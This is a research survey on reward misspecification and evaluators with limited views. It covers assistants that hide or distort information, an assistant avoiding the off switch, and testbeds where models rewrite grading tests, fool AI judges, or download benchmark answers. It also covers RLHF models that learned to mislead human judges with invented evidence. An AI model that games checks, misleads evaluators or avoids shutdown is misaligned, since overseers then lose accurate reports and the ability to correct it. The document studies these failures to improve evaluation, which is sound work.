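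An assistant may distort what a human sees in order to learn what the human wants. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about its brand. Both available machines have ordinary processors, so their choice from an honest list would reveal only which brand they prefer. The assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, sees which the human picks, and uses what it learns when it later has to choose for them. This gives the human a false belief, even though the purpose is to serve them better. The incentive disappears if the human can tell the assistant what they prefer. Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make many decisions, where asking each time would be a burden. Their case is less convincing when a single question would be enough.

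Withholding information can help a human by making a decision easier. Suppose a human has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary gives only the better setting, so its reader expects a gain of 4. If the human follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the average gain is 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, a difference of under 2%. The summary does better because readers of the manual choose wrongly more often when only 1 is at stake. Emmons and colleagues attribute the result to a long manual being easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include length. The example proves that an incentive to withhold information can exist, but gives little reason to think it is large.

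### Single actions and whole policies

According to a standard theorem of decision theory, free information never makes a rational person worse off. These results seem to conflict with that theorem, but the conflict disappears when the human knows the assistant's policy. Someone who knows that the assistant removes all the incompatible versions and no others can learn from the filtered list which versions are compatible, which they couldn't have learned from the full list.

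Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference for policies as well as for actions. A policy interferes if, at some step, the assistant could have followed a different rule that had the same effects but told the human more, assuming the human knows which rule the assistant follows. They prove that every assistance game has an optimal pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant, in which the assistant's policy does not interfere. The main idea of the proof is to replace an interfering policy with a more informative one, since the human can always ignore the extra information and act as before.

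The theorem proves that such a pair exists, but not that real people would act as it requires. In the example with the two computers, the human could signal a preference for graphics machines by choosing the first of two ordinary ones, but only if the human and the assistant had agreed on that code. If the human instead picks the machine they like better, the best assistant does interfere, even at the level of its whole policy. The same holds in the example with the manual, where the human makes Boltzmann-rational mistakes.

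Knowing the policy also keeps the human's beliefs accurate on average. Hiding information makes the human less certain, but they can allow for it, so Emmons and colleagues call this interference instead of deception. The evaluator in the theory of deceptive inflation doesn't know the policy. A user who didn't know that the assistant filters the list would believe that the missing versions don't exist, although they would still choose a good version.

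To measure the trade-off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a human choosing among five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees only one attribute of each product. The assistant sees the other attribute of some products and can hide up to four products, which the human then can't choose. The human follows the Boltzmann rule. They ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

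When the assistant knew nothing that the human didn't, each additional hidden product lowered the average result. Hiding helped more when the assistant knew more, but its value also depended on how well the human chose. When the assistant had two private observations and the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for the human. Under the rules of the game, this should give about 1.21 on average, compared with 1 for a random choice. With a more rational human, hiding that many products wasted too much of what the human knew, and hiding fewer was better.

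The simulation confirms that private information gives the assistant a reason to hide things and that the assistant can hide too much. But the simulated human never wonders why a product is missing, and the assistant can communicate only by veto. An assistant working with people who can read a recommendation would presumably have less reason to hide anything.

### Avoiding the off switch

A shared goal doesn't guarantee that the assistant will let the human stop it either. In the original off-switch game, the human knows how good the assistant's plan is, so the assistant loses nothing by waiting for a rational human's approval. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) consider cases where the assistant may know things the human doesn't. They find that when both play optimally, the assistant sometimes avoids being switched off even if the human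 is perfectly rational.

For example, an assistant knows whether a software update is critical or minor, and the user knows whether they are busy. All four combinations are equally likely, and cancelling the update is worth 0.

| | User is free | User is busy |
|---|---|---|
| Critical update | 6 | 4 |
| Minor update | 1 | −3 |

If the assistant always asks, a busy user can't tell whether an update is critical or minor, expects 0.5 on average from allowing it, and allows it. The overall average is 2. If the assistant installs critical updates without asking and asks only about minor ones, a busy user can infer from being asked that the update is minor and refuses it, which raises the average to 2.75.

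A message saying "this one is critical" would solve the problem here. But Garber and colleagues found that a limited ability to communicate can also make an assistant defer to the human less often. These results assume that the assistant's goal really is the human's, so they are no reason to trust an assistant whose goal might be different. Both assistants would sometimes act without permission, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by that behavior alone.

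### Scoring concealment

A test that counts hidden messages as failures would penalize the assistant that removed three of the four versions from the CUDA list, although doing so raised the human's chance of success from 25% to 100%. It would give a perfect score to the overjustifying agent with the old graphics card, which hides nothing but has a true return of −2.5 when 1 was possible. Whether an agent hides messages therefore doesn't prove whether its reward was right.

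To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to know the true return and compare the policy with one that reveals more but otherwise has the same effects. If the human does better with the fuller information, the concealment was harmful. To establish deceptive inflation, the tester must also measure average overestimation and the observed return.

The testbed must also give the evaluator a use for the information. In the installation examples, the evaluator only judges, so hiding an error can never help them. If the evaluator also had to make a later decision, such as whether to run an experiment that needs CUDA, the tester could measure the harm from concealment directly instead of setting it through the penalty r.

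Such comparisons are much harder outside a testbed, because nobody knows the true return. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could show when they have withheld something and let users override that decision. A user who can restore the full list of versions can at least check whether the assistant left out anything they wanted.

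## What the evaluator sees in existing reward testbeds

Researchers have built many testbeds in which the proxy reward is wrong. Whether a testbed can show errors caused by a limited view depends on what the evaluator sees.

### Missing and misused information

Suppose a program runs code against a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass. Correct code and faulty code that both pass get the same reward, but this doesn't by itself show that the program has a limited view. If it did, every wrong verdict would show a limited view, because a verdict never contains the details behind it.

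The comparison therefore has to start from the evaluator's input, which in this example is the code itself. If a better program could work out the true reward from the same input, the evaluator misused the information it had; otherwise, it lacked the information it needed.

### Ten testbeds compared

The table below applies this question to ten designs that measure the truth separately from the proxy. Three come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grid environments in which an agent moves one cell at a time.

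Six of the testbeds come from 2026 papers on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program or an AI model checks each answer and the result becomes the reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lets a model edit the tests that grade its arithmetic. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) asks for a general rule but checks only examples. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models to judge medical and scientific answers, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses them to judge mathematical ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for explaining access decisions, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses wrongly accepted answers in general.

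The tenth is *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on a simulated phone. It uses 450 hand-labelled runs to measure how often its evaluator errs, although it was not designed to study wrong rewards.

| Testbed | What the policy sees | Basis of the true reward | Basis of the proxy | Can runs with different true returns look the same to the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
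| Boat race, Leike and colleagues | The whole board | Net clockwise movement | Arrow tiles entered clockwise | No, it misuses the boat's positions |
| Absent supervisor, Leike and colleagues | The whole board, and whether a supervisor is present | A penalty for every crossing of a yellow tile | The same penalty, but only if the supervisor is present | No, it withholds a penalty |
| Tomato watering, Leike and colleagues | The board, unless a bucket covers the agent's sensors | Tomatoes that are watered | Tomatoes that look watered | Yes, it lacks information |
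| Arithmetic with editable tests, Khalifa and colleagues | A problem file and a test file | The answer, checked against the original problem | The result of the test file after any edits | No, it relies on edited files |
| Rules about trains, Helff and colleagues | Facts about trains and where they go | Whether the rule still works after renaming the trains | Whether the rule works on the original trains | No, it checks too little |
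| Rubric grading, Mahmoud and colleagues | The question | Verdicts of three stronger AI judges | One judge's verdict on the same answer and criteria | No, it misjudges the answer |
| Accepted errors, Moya and colleagues | The prompt | A correctness label for each response | An imperfect verdict on the same response | No, it misjudges the response |
| Access decisions, Arunkumar and colleagues | A case decided by an access gate | How well the cited reasons match the real ones | One of seven degraded versions of that score | In two of the seven versions, if discarded details count as missing |
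| Judges of mathematics, Lyu and colleagues | The problem | A program that compares the answer with a reference | An AI judge that compares it with the same reference | No, it misjudges the answer |
| Simulated phone, Froger and colleagues | Messages and what its apps return | Human labels for 450 runs | Actions that change something, compared with annotated ones | No, as far as completing the task is concerned |

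The evaluator receives enough information in eight of these ten designs, but not in tomato watering. The access decisions design is borderline.

The ten testbeds are well-known or recent designs with a separate measure of the truth, and three come from one suite. The selection excludes studies built to restrict the evaluator's view. The count shows that a researcher can work with several prominent testbeds and never encounter a limited view, but it gives no estimate for the field as a whole because the sample is not random.

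The count does not include two older designs. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) used hand-written proxies in four simulated environments and found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Some of its proxies measure the right quantity over only part of the environment. The evaluator's view would be limited if the rest had no sensors, but the simulator tracks everything, so the designer can extend the formula to cover the rest.

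A 2022 study of over-optimised reward models by Gao and colleagues used a learned "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and measured how far training on a proxy departed from it. Reward models ordinarily read the whole answer. If both the gold model and the proxy read all of it, the proxy's errors come from what it failed to learn.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reuses the tomato watering and absent supervisor environments and adds simulated robots with false sources of reward that represent tampering or faulty sensors. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants exploits in text games so that a program can detect when an agent uses them.

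### Tomatoes under a bucket

In tomato watering, the agent waters a plant by walking onto its tile, and every plant has a 3% chance of drying out at each step. The proxy counts the plants that look watered. One cell contains a bucket, and an agent that steps into that cell sees every plant as watered. It then receives the maximum score while the plants dry out.

From inside the bucket, the picture is the same whether every plant is watered or none is, so no program could work out from that picture how many plants are watered. Earlier pictures would help, because they would show that plants that now look watered were dry a moment ago, with nobody near them since. The reward formula doesn't use this clue, so the problem is partly missing information and partly poor use of the information available.

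The bucket limits the policy's own view by covering its sensors, unlike in the theory of Lang and colleagues. A watered plant always looks watered, so the evaluator can only err by overestimating. Because underestimation is zero under every policy and can't fall, tomato watering can show deceptive inflation but never overjustification.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) presented this environment as text to four language models. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. Because underestimation is zero, a model's average overestimation is its observed return minus its true return.

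| Model | True return | Observed return | Average overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3.41 | 13.26 | 9.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3.64 | 10.72 | 7.08 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.78 | 7.78 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 0 |

With Qwen3-235B-Instruct as the reference policy, GPT-5-mini meets the definition of deceptive inflation. Its observed return is 8.25 higher and its true return is 1.60 lower, so its overestimation is 9.85 greater.

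It is less clear whether GPT-5-mini meets the definition relative to the best policy. Çağatan and Zhao estimate the highest possible true return at about 15. A policy that achieved this return without the bucket would also look better than GPT-5-mini, which would rule out deceptive inflation. But they base the estimate on the original paper, where episodes last up to 100 steps, so the real maximum may be much lower.

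These results also provide little evidence about how a limited view affects training. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but in four other environments. They didn't tell the four models in the table what the task was, so a model might have entered the bucket out of confusion. In another environment, Qwen3-235B-Thinking walked into a cell that switched it off because it mistook the cell for something to collect.

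Tomato gridworlds can also produce a different kind of error. In the one used in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the true reward counts only the first visit to each plant. After 1,800 comparisons, many of which favoured visiting more tomato tiles, the learned reward counted every entry to a tomato tile. The agent then stayed on a single tile. The reward model had generalised badly from the comparisons, although nothing had hidden the plants.

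### Evaluators that had enough information

In the boat race, the agent should sail clockwise around a track, and the proxy reward gives it 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. The agent can get just as much reward by moving back and forth over one arrow. The program that computes the reward has access to the boat's position at every step, so fixing the error only requires a better formula, such as one that rewards net clockwise movement.

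Helff and colleagues ran an experiment that separates misused information from missing information particularly well. They gave a model facts about some trains and told it which ones travel east. The model had to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The evaluator applied the model's rule to the same trains, so a model could pass by just listing the eastbound trains by name.

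To catch this, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars, leave their colours and other features unchanged, and test the same answer again. The rule about red cars still works, but the list now refers to trains that don't exist. A program can generate the renamed trains from the originals, so the stricter check needs no new information.

They then trained two identical models with different evaluators. The gap between the answers that passed and the answers that also survived renaming kept growing under the weaker check but stayed close to zero under the stricter one. A better program could not have closed the gap if the original evaluator had lacked the information it needed. The experiment covers only one family of puzzles, but it is strong evidence that the weak check caused the shortcuts there.

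The same paper compares released models, where the cause is harder to isolate. GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. The models trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, produced none.

In *Countdown-Code*, the evaluator relies on two files that the model can change. The model must combine some numbers to reach a target, using each number once. One file states the problem and leaves a space for the answer, and the other tests the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, while the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem.

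Khalifa and colleagues first trained models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. They then used reinforcement learning to train on the proxy plus a small reward for correct formatting. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96.3% of problems, almost always by rewriting the test so that any answer would pass. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they trained with reinforcement learning alone, cheated on 60.7% by changing the target to a number it could reach.

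Rewriting the test interferes with the scoring, while changing the target leaves the test alone but makes it check the answer to a different question. Anyone with the original problem can see both kinds of cheating in the files, and the training program has that problem, so it has the information it needs.

### AI judges and the choice of a standard

AI judges can make large mistakes even when they see the whole answer. Lyu and colleagues gave seven judges a policy's answer to a mathematics problem along with the correct answer. One judge accepted a lone opening brace as correct on 63% of problems. A simple program given the same correct answer agreed with a hand check on 195 of 200 responses.

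In their main result, Lyu and colleagues identified which of the tricks that fool a judge a policy exploits first. They multiplied how often the starting policy produced each trick by how often the judge accepted it. For example, a trick that appears in 2% of 256 responses and works 60% of the time earns about three rewards per training step. The policy learned to exploit a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first was always the trick with the highest product. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those 12 runs.

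The untouched model almost never produced these tricks, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its fine-tuning data. The same problem can affect experiments on limited views, because training can't reward a policy for hiding errors if it never tries to. An experimenter who finds no deceptive inflation should check how often the policy tried the behaviour that would have produced it.

Mahmoud and colleagues study judges that mark each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. Among the criteria that the training judge had begun to accept as met, they measured the share that three stronger judges all rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medical answers and from 63% to 75% for scientific ones. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects and showed no upward trend.

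All the judges had the same answers and rubrics, so they differed in how well they read them. The most common failure was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. But the stronger judges can also be wrong, and the testbed can reveal overestimation only where they disagree with the training judge. Even with the stronger training judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original one. The rubric left out qualities that the judges could see, such as conciseness.

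Moya and colleagues prove that a testbed needs some independent measure of the truth. Suppose someone has a complete record of the prompts, responses and verdicts from a training run, but no other information about which responses are correct. The record would look the same if every accepted response were correct, because only the verdicts affect training. Any alarm based on the record would therefore go off equally often whether or not there were errors.

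Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses and use the results to correct training. They prove that a strong enough correction makes accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely at the current policy. They also assume that the evaluator never rejects a correct response, which makes underestimation zero. Overjustification therefore cannot occur in their framework, just as it cannot in tomato watering.

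*Gaia2* reverses the arrangement in Lang and colleagues' theory by giving the agent the limited view. The simulated phone holds 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of data, not counting the contents of its files, and the agent sees only what it retrieves. The evaluator checks every action that changes the phone but ignores what the agent reads. On the 450 labelled runs, it agreed with people 98% of the time, compared with 72% for an AI judge alone.

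Froger and colleagues also report precision and recall, from which one can estimate both kinds of error. The AI judge alone wrongly approved roughly 23% of runs (its average overestimation) and wrongly rejected about 5% (its average underestimation). The agreement rate alone would not show that most of its mistakes were wrong approvals.

### An evaluator that throws details away

The borderline case in the table is an access gate that allows or blocks requests. Its rules use ten features, such as the requested tool and the user's role, which have 124,416 possible combinations. A program can calculate exactly which features determined each decision. The model must explain a decision by citing those features, and the true reward falls if it omits relevant ones or adds irrelevant ones.

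Arunkumar and colleagues compare this exact score with seven degraded versions, one of which checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Training on that version produced a proxy score of 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three mattered. If those three were among the eight, the explanation had perfect recall but a precision of only 3/8, so its true score would be about 0.55, while the degraded version would give it full marks. The evaluator had the whole list but misused it by not penalising the extra features.

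Two other versions discard details before they calculate a score. One checks whether the explanation states the right decision but ignores the reasons. The other merges related features, so it doesn't distinguish between three warning flags the model might cite. Both behave like an evaluator with a limited view, although the training program still has the complete explanation. They count as lacking information only if the discarded text is not considered part of what the evaluator receives.

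Discarding the reasons did surprisingly little harm. The model already stated the right decisions, so it received the maximum reward almost immediately and learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Its true score ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of its starting score.

Its average overestimation at the end was therefore about 0.29. Models trained on the exact score reached 0.871 on average, so the same evaluator would overrate them by only about 0.13 if they also stated the right decisions. Both sets of models would then have an observed return of about 1, and a tie doesn't count as deceptive inflation. To produce deceptive inflation, a testbed must let worse work look better than good work, not just equally good.

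### Converting the absent supervisor

The proxy's scores show that the absent supervisor does not have a limited view, although it seems to. The agent gains 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. The short route crosses a yellow tile, for which the proxy deducts another 30 only if the supervisor is present, while the true reward deducts it either way.

Suppose the short route takes 4 steps and the long one takes 10. When the supervisor is absent, the proxy gives 46 for the short route and 40 for the long one. An evaluator who assigns these scores must know how many steps the agent took, and the agent can reach the goal in 4 steps only by crossing the tile. The short route's true value is 16, and no belief consistent with the evidence could justify a score of 46.

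A small change would limit what the evaluator sees. The yellow tile would be harmless in half of the episodes and harmful in the other half, and only the policy would see which. The true return would be 46 for crossing a harmless tile, 16 for crossing a harmful one, and 40 for the long route in either case.

The observation function for an absent supervisor outputs only how long the agent took. Let q be the probability this supervisor assigns to a harmful crossing after a four-step arrival. The observed return is then 46 − 30q for a four-step arrival and 40 for a slow one. The original proxy corresponds to q = 0, where the supervisor completely trusts that no harmful crossing occurred.

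The reference policy takes the short route when the tile is harmless and the long route when it is harmful, and its average true return is 43. The experimenter logs G and G_obs in every episode and averages the two errors separately. The table gives the values the experimenter should find for a trusting supervisor and a suspicious one.

| Policy | J | J_obs, q = 0.1 | E+ | E− | J_obs, q = 0.5 | E+ | E− |
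|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short only if harmless (reference) | 43 | 41.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 35.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Always short | 31 | 43 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 31 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Always long | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Short only if harmful | 28 | 41.5 | 13.5 | 0 | 35.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

At q = 0.1, training on the observed return selects the policy that always takes the short route. Compared with the reference policy, overestimation rises by 13.5 and the observed return rises by 1.5, so the selected policy shows deceptive inflation. The true return falls by 12.

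At q = 0.5, training selects the policy that always takes the long route. The agent avoids a harmless shortcut because using it would look suspicious. Underestimation falls from 7.5 to 0, but the true return also falls by 3. This combination is called overjustification.

The choice switches at q = 0.2, where all four policies tie. Training does not favor the reference policy at any value of q, because the supervisor can't reward crossing only when it is harmless.

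The full-view control keeps the same board and true reward but makes the supervisor present, so the supervisor sees what kind of tile the agent crossed. Both errors are then zero under every policy, and the reference policy has the highest observed return, 43. If the trained agent still chooses another policy, the cause is the training rather than the supervisor's view. Leike and colleagues already make the supervisor present in a random half of the episodes and tell the agent whether the supervisor is there. One training run could therefore cover both conditions, as long as the experimenter reports them separately.

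These figures come from arithmetic, so a training run is still needed to test whether an agent finds the policies. The agent's behaviour can also make either of the supervisor's beliefs wrong, so q has to stay fixed during the run. If the supervisor trusts quick arrivals, the agent always takes the short route, and half of its crossings do harm. If the supervisor assumes that half of all quick arrivals did harm, the agent stops using the short route, and the supervisor gets no new evidence to correct that assumption.

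## Experiments that limit what the evaluator sees

Only an experiment can show whether a policy trained under a limited view fools real people. Measuring deceptive inflation as defined requires the true return and the evaluator's estimate of it, on the same scale, for both the trained policy and a reference policy. The main experiment with human judges reports only some of these figures, but the rest can be calculated from those.

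### Simulated overseers

The simplest experiments use a program as the overseer. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 experiment by Cloud and others in which a policy can reach either a diamond, which is good, or a ghost, which is bad. In the baseline condition, the overseer gets no information about which one the policy has reached, and the policy learns to approach the ghost.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the error. Reaching the diamond earns 1, reaching the ghost earns −1, and each step subtracts 0.1. The diamond is four steps away and the ghost is two. An overseer who counts the steps but thinks the two goals are equally likely values reaching either one at 0, the average of 1 and −1.

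| Policy | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the diamond | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the ghost | −1.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 0 |

Training picks the ghost because it is closer. This is deceptive inflation, since both overestimation and the observed return rise. It also meets the definition of overjustification, although the policy, like the agent that skipped NumPy, gives up nothing to inform the overseer.

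Lang and Forré also cite a 2024 experiment by Denison and others in which a language model edited a file without the simulated evaluator's knowledge, convincing the evaluator that a checklist was complete. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, object that Denison's team used brittle rewards designed for a model to exploit. Wen and Zhong's team wanted to know whether ordinary training would also produce a misleading model, and whether it would mislead people.

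### Readers with three minutes

Wen's team used two tasks. In the first, a language model was given a question about a long passage, chose between two possible answers, and argued for its choice. The passages came from the QuALITY dataset and averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. Groups of three to five people had already determined the right answers without a time limit. In the second task, the model wrote programs for problems from APPS, a dataset with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

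The policies were small models with 7 billion parameters. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. People in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and people's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63).

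Human judges then assessed answers from the models before and after training, without knowing which model had written each one. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. An answer counted as approved if a judge gave it more than a 50% chance of being right. Each comparison covered 250 questions or problems.

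After training, the judges approved more answers and made more mistakes, but correctness hardly changed. For right-or-wrong answers, the error rate is average E+ plus average E−, and the approval rate minus the share correct is average E+ minus average E−. Adding the two equations gives

2 × average E+ = error rate + approval rate − share correct.

The table applies this to the changes during training, in percentage points, on the assumption that correctness stayed exactly the same.

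| Task and training reward | Approval rate | Error rate | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | +15.6 | +10.8 | +4.8 |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | +7.4 | +8.4 | −1.0 |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | +14.4 | +14.35 | +0.05 |

Each point of real improvement in correctness would lower the figure for E+ by half a point. Overestimation would therefore have risen in all three cases even if correctness had improved by 16 points. Approval also rose, so all three trained models meet the definition of deceptive inflation relative to their starting models.

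Wen and colleagues measured how often judges approved wrong answers, using about 100 questions in each case that both versions of a model got wrong. The share approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. With the task-specific reward model, the judges' overall error rate reached 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

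The judges took as much care with the trained models as with the originals. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for most judges (71% in one question-answering condition, 76% in the other, and 90% for programs), so a few gullible people don't explain the result. The programming result is the weakest statistically, with ten judges and a p-value of 0.049.

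The starting model isn't quite the right comparison, because the theory's reference is the model that training would have produced without the limited view. Wen and colleagues provide a better one by training further models on the true reward and having people judge them on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the original rewards. The directions of these changes also fit deceptive inflation, and they make it unlikely that reinforcement learning makes a model misleading no matter which reward is used.

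### Missing evidence, time and skill

The people who judged the answers in this experiment had access to the whole passage, but the time limit kept them from reading all of it. They had about three minutes, and a passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

Extra time would help evaluators detect some of the models' tricks more than others. After training, the question-answering models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics that weren't in the passage. A reader with time could have checked the passage for them. The models also quoted genuine passages selectively, which a reader can detect only by understanding the rest of the text. And they made arguments with subtle causal fallacies, which were visible in the answers but took skill to notice.

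The programming judges could see all of the code. The trained model's wrong programs used fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the judges found them harder to follow and relied on tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but it passed every test the judge wrote, while the original model's program failed the first one. With more time, judges could have written more tests, and better programmers might have chosen more revealing ones.

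Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the judges' skill, so their results don't show how much each contributed. The groups who settled the QuALITY answers show that people can agree on an answer when they have enough time, but those groups never saw a model's polished argument for the wrong one. Asking the same judges again with unlimited time would separate the two causes, except that some judges might be reluctant to change their minds.

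The team also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them in response to a trigger. It did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. This may be because the RLHF model doesn't represent its wrong programs as wrong.

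### A reward model that never saw the story

The question-answering experiment did limit what the evaluator saw, but during training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story. Such a reward model gives an argument the same score whether or not a sentence it quotes is in the story.

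The policy didn't see the full stories either, because the training program cut each one off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% of the questions had become impossible to answer. A model that answered the remaining 12–14% correctly and guessed the rest would be right about 57% of the time. It might do slightly better by noticing which answer sounds more plausible, but training had little room to improve accuracy.

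When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, about 98% of the resulting model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. About half of those answers must have been wrong, and the model had to defend them using a story it had mostly not read. This explains much of the invented evidence.

They then gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read longer texts, and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In a further run they kept the newer model and the reasoning but withheld the stories again, and accuracy stayed close to 50%.

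Access to the story made a large difference between these two runs. Because the policy and the reward model either both had the story or both lacked it, the comparison can't separate the effect of the policy's access from the effect of the reward model's.

| | Reward model without the story | Reward model with the story |
|---|---|---|
| Policy sees the opening | Accuracy stays near 50% | Neither team ran this |
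| Policy sees everything | Neither team ran this | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% |

The theory of Lang and colleagues describes the lower left cell, where the policy is informed and the evaluator is not. Such a policy would gain nothing from knowing whether a quotation was real, so the theory gives no reason to expect the improvement to 72%. Accuracy could still rise if the right answer is usually easier to argue for. Running this cell would show how much of the original result came from the evaluator's limited view, although each full-story run needed eight large processors for about three days.

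Chandna and colleagues report no reward hacking in their run without the stories, because they count it only if the proxy reward rises while accuracy falls. Deceptive inflation doesn't require accuracy to fall, so the run could still contain it. We can't check this from the reward model's scores, because they are on an arbitrary scale and subtracting accuracy from them would be meaningless.

Wen's team defended withholding the story in a reply printed with the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said they did it to represent people who have no time to check a long article. They added that popular training software commonly shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

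The reply is reasonable as a description of hurried evaluators, but it doesn't support the paper's claim to have studied standard practice. The paper doesn't mention the missing story, and the task-specific reward model learned from people who judged without a time limit. A developer who wanted correct answers would also avoid training a model on questions it can't answer. The result is good evidence that training against an evaluator with a limited view can produce arguments that mislead people who have the full text but little time, but it is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this.

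The critique weakens the programming result less. Chandna and colleagues found that the training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code. But in the forum version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, and they didn't repeat any of the human judgements. The programming experiment is also the least informative about limited views, because the reward program had all of the code and could have run all 34 tests, but ran only the two easiest. Those two tests belong to the full set, so no correct program could fail them. Underestimation by this reward is therefore always zero, which rules out overjustification during training.

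### Judging agents from their transcripts

An evaluator of a software agent often reads a transcript of the agent's actions that leaves out much of what happened on the machine. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied attempts by agents to cheat on three benchmarks. The study assembled 456 human-labelled runs from more than 31,000 public ones, and 314 of the 456 contained reward hacking.

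In one task, an agent has to work out which billing records belong to the same customer. In one run, the agent built a matching method from the records. In another, it found the answers in a public code repository, downloaded them and converted them to the required format. Both runs got full marks because the scoring program received only the final file, which doesn't show how the agent made it. Giving the evaluator the transcript would help, since it shows the download.

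Other cases need records from the host, the system that runs the evaluation. These records show, for example, which files reached the scoring program and where the final score came from. The annotators couldn't identify a standard enabling condition for 43% of the exploits they classified. For about half of those exploits, they could reach a verdict only because the reward records and the scoring program's output had survived.

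To test how much the host's records matter, Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 only the task, the agent's transcript and the final result, and asked whether the agent had cheated. The model judged each transcript three times and was right in 36.4% of trials. When the majority of its three verdicts counted as its answer, it missed 65% of the cheating runs and accused 62.5% of the honest ones.

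Zheng and colleagues write that they sampled 40 "reward-hacking and non-reward-hacking trajectories" from 26 tasks, which could mean 40 in total or 40 of each kind. The percentages fit only 40 of each, because no division of 40 runs into two groups produces both rates. With 40 of each, the model missed 26 cheating runs and wrongly flagged 25 honest ones. The majority verdicts were therefore right in 29 of 80 cases, or 36.25%, which agrees with the accuracy per trial.

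The 80 runs came from 26 tasks, about three per task, and a model that misunderstands a task will probably misjudge several of its runs. Zheng and colleagues' margin of 4.4 points either way seems to describe variation between trials. It doesn't cover the uncertainty from having so few tasks, so the model's accuracy on other tasks could be quite different. Accuracy on a balanced sample also doesn't show how often such a detector would be right in practice, where the share of cheating runs may be far from half.

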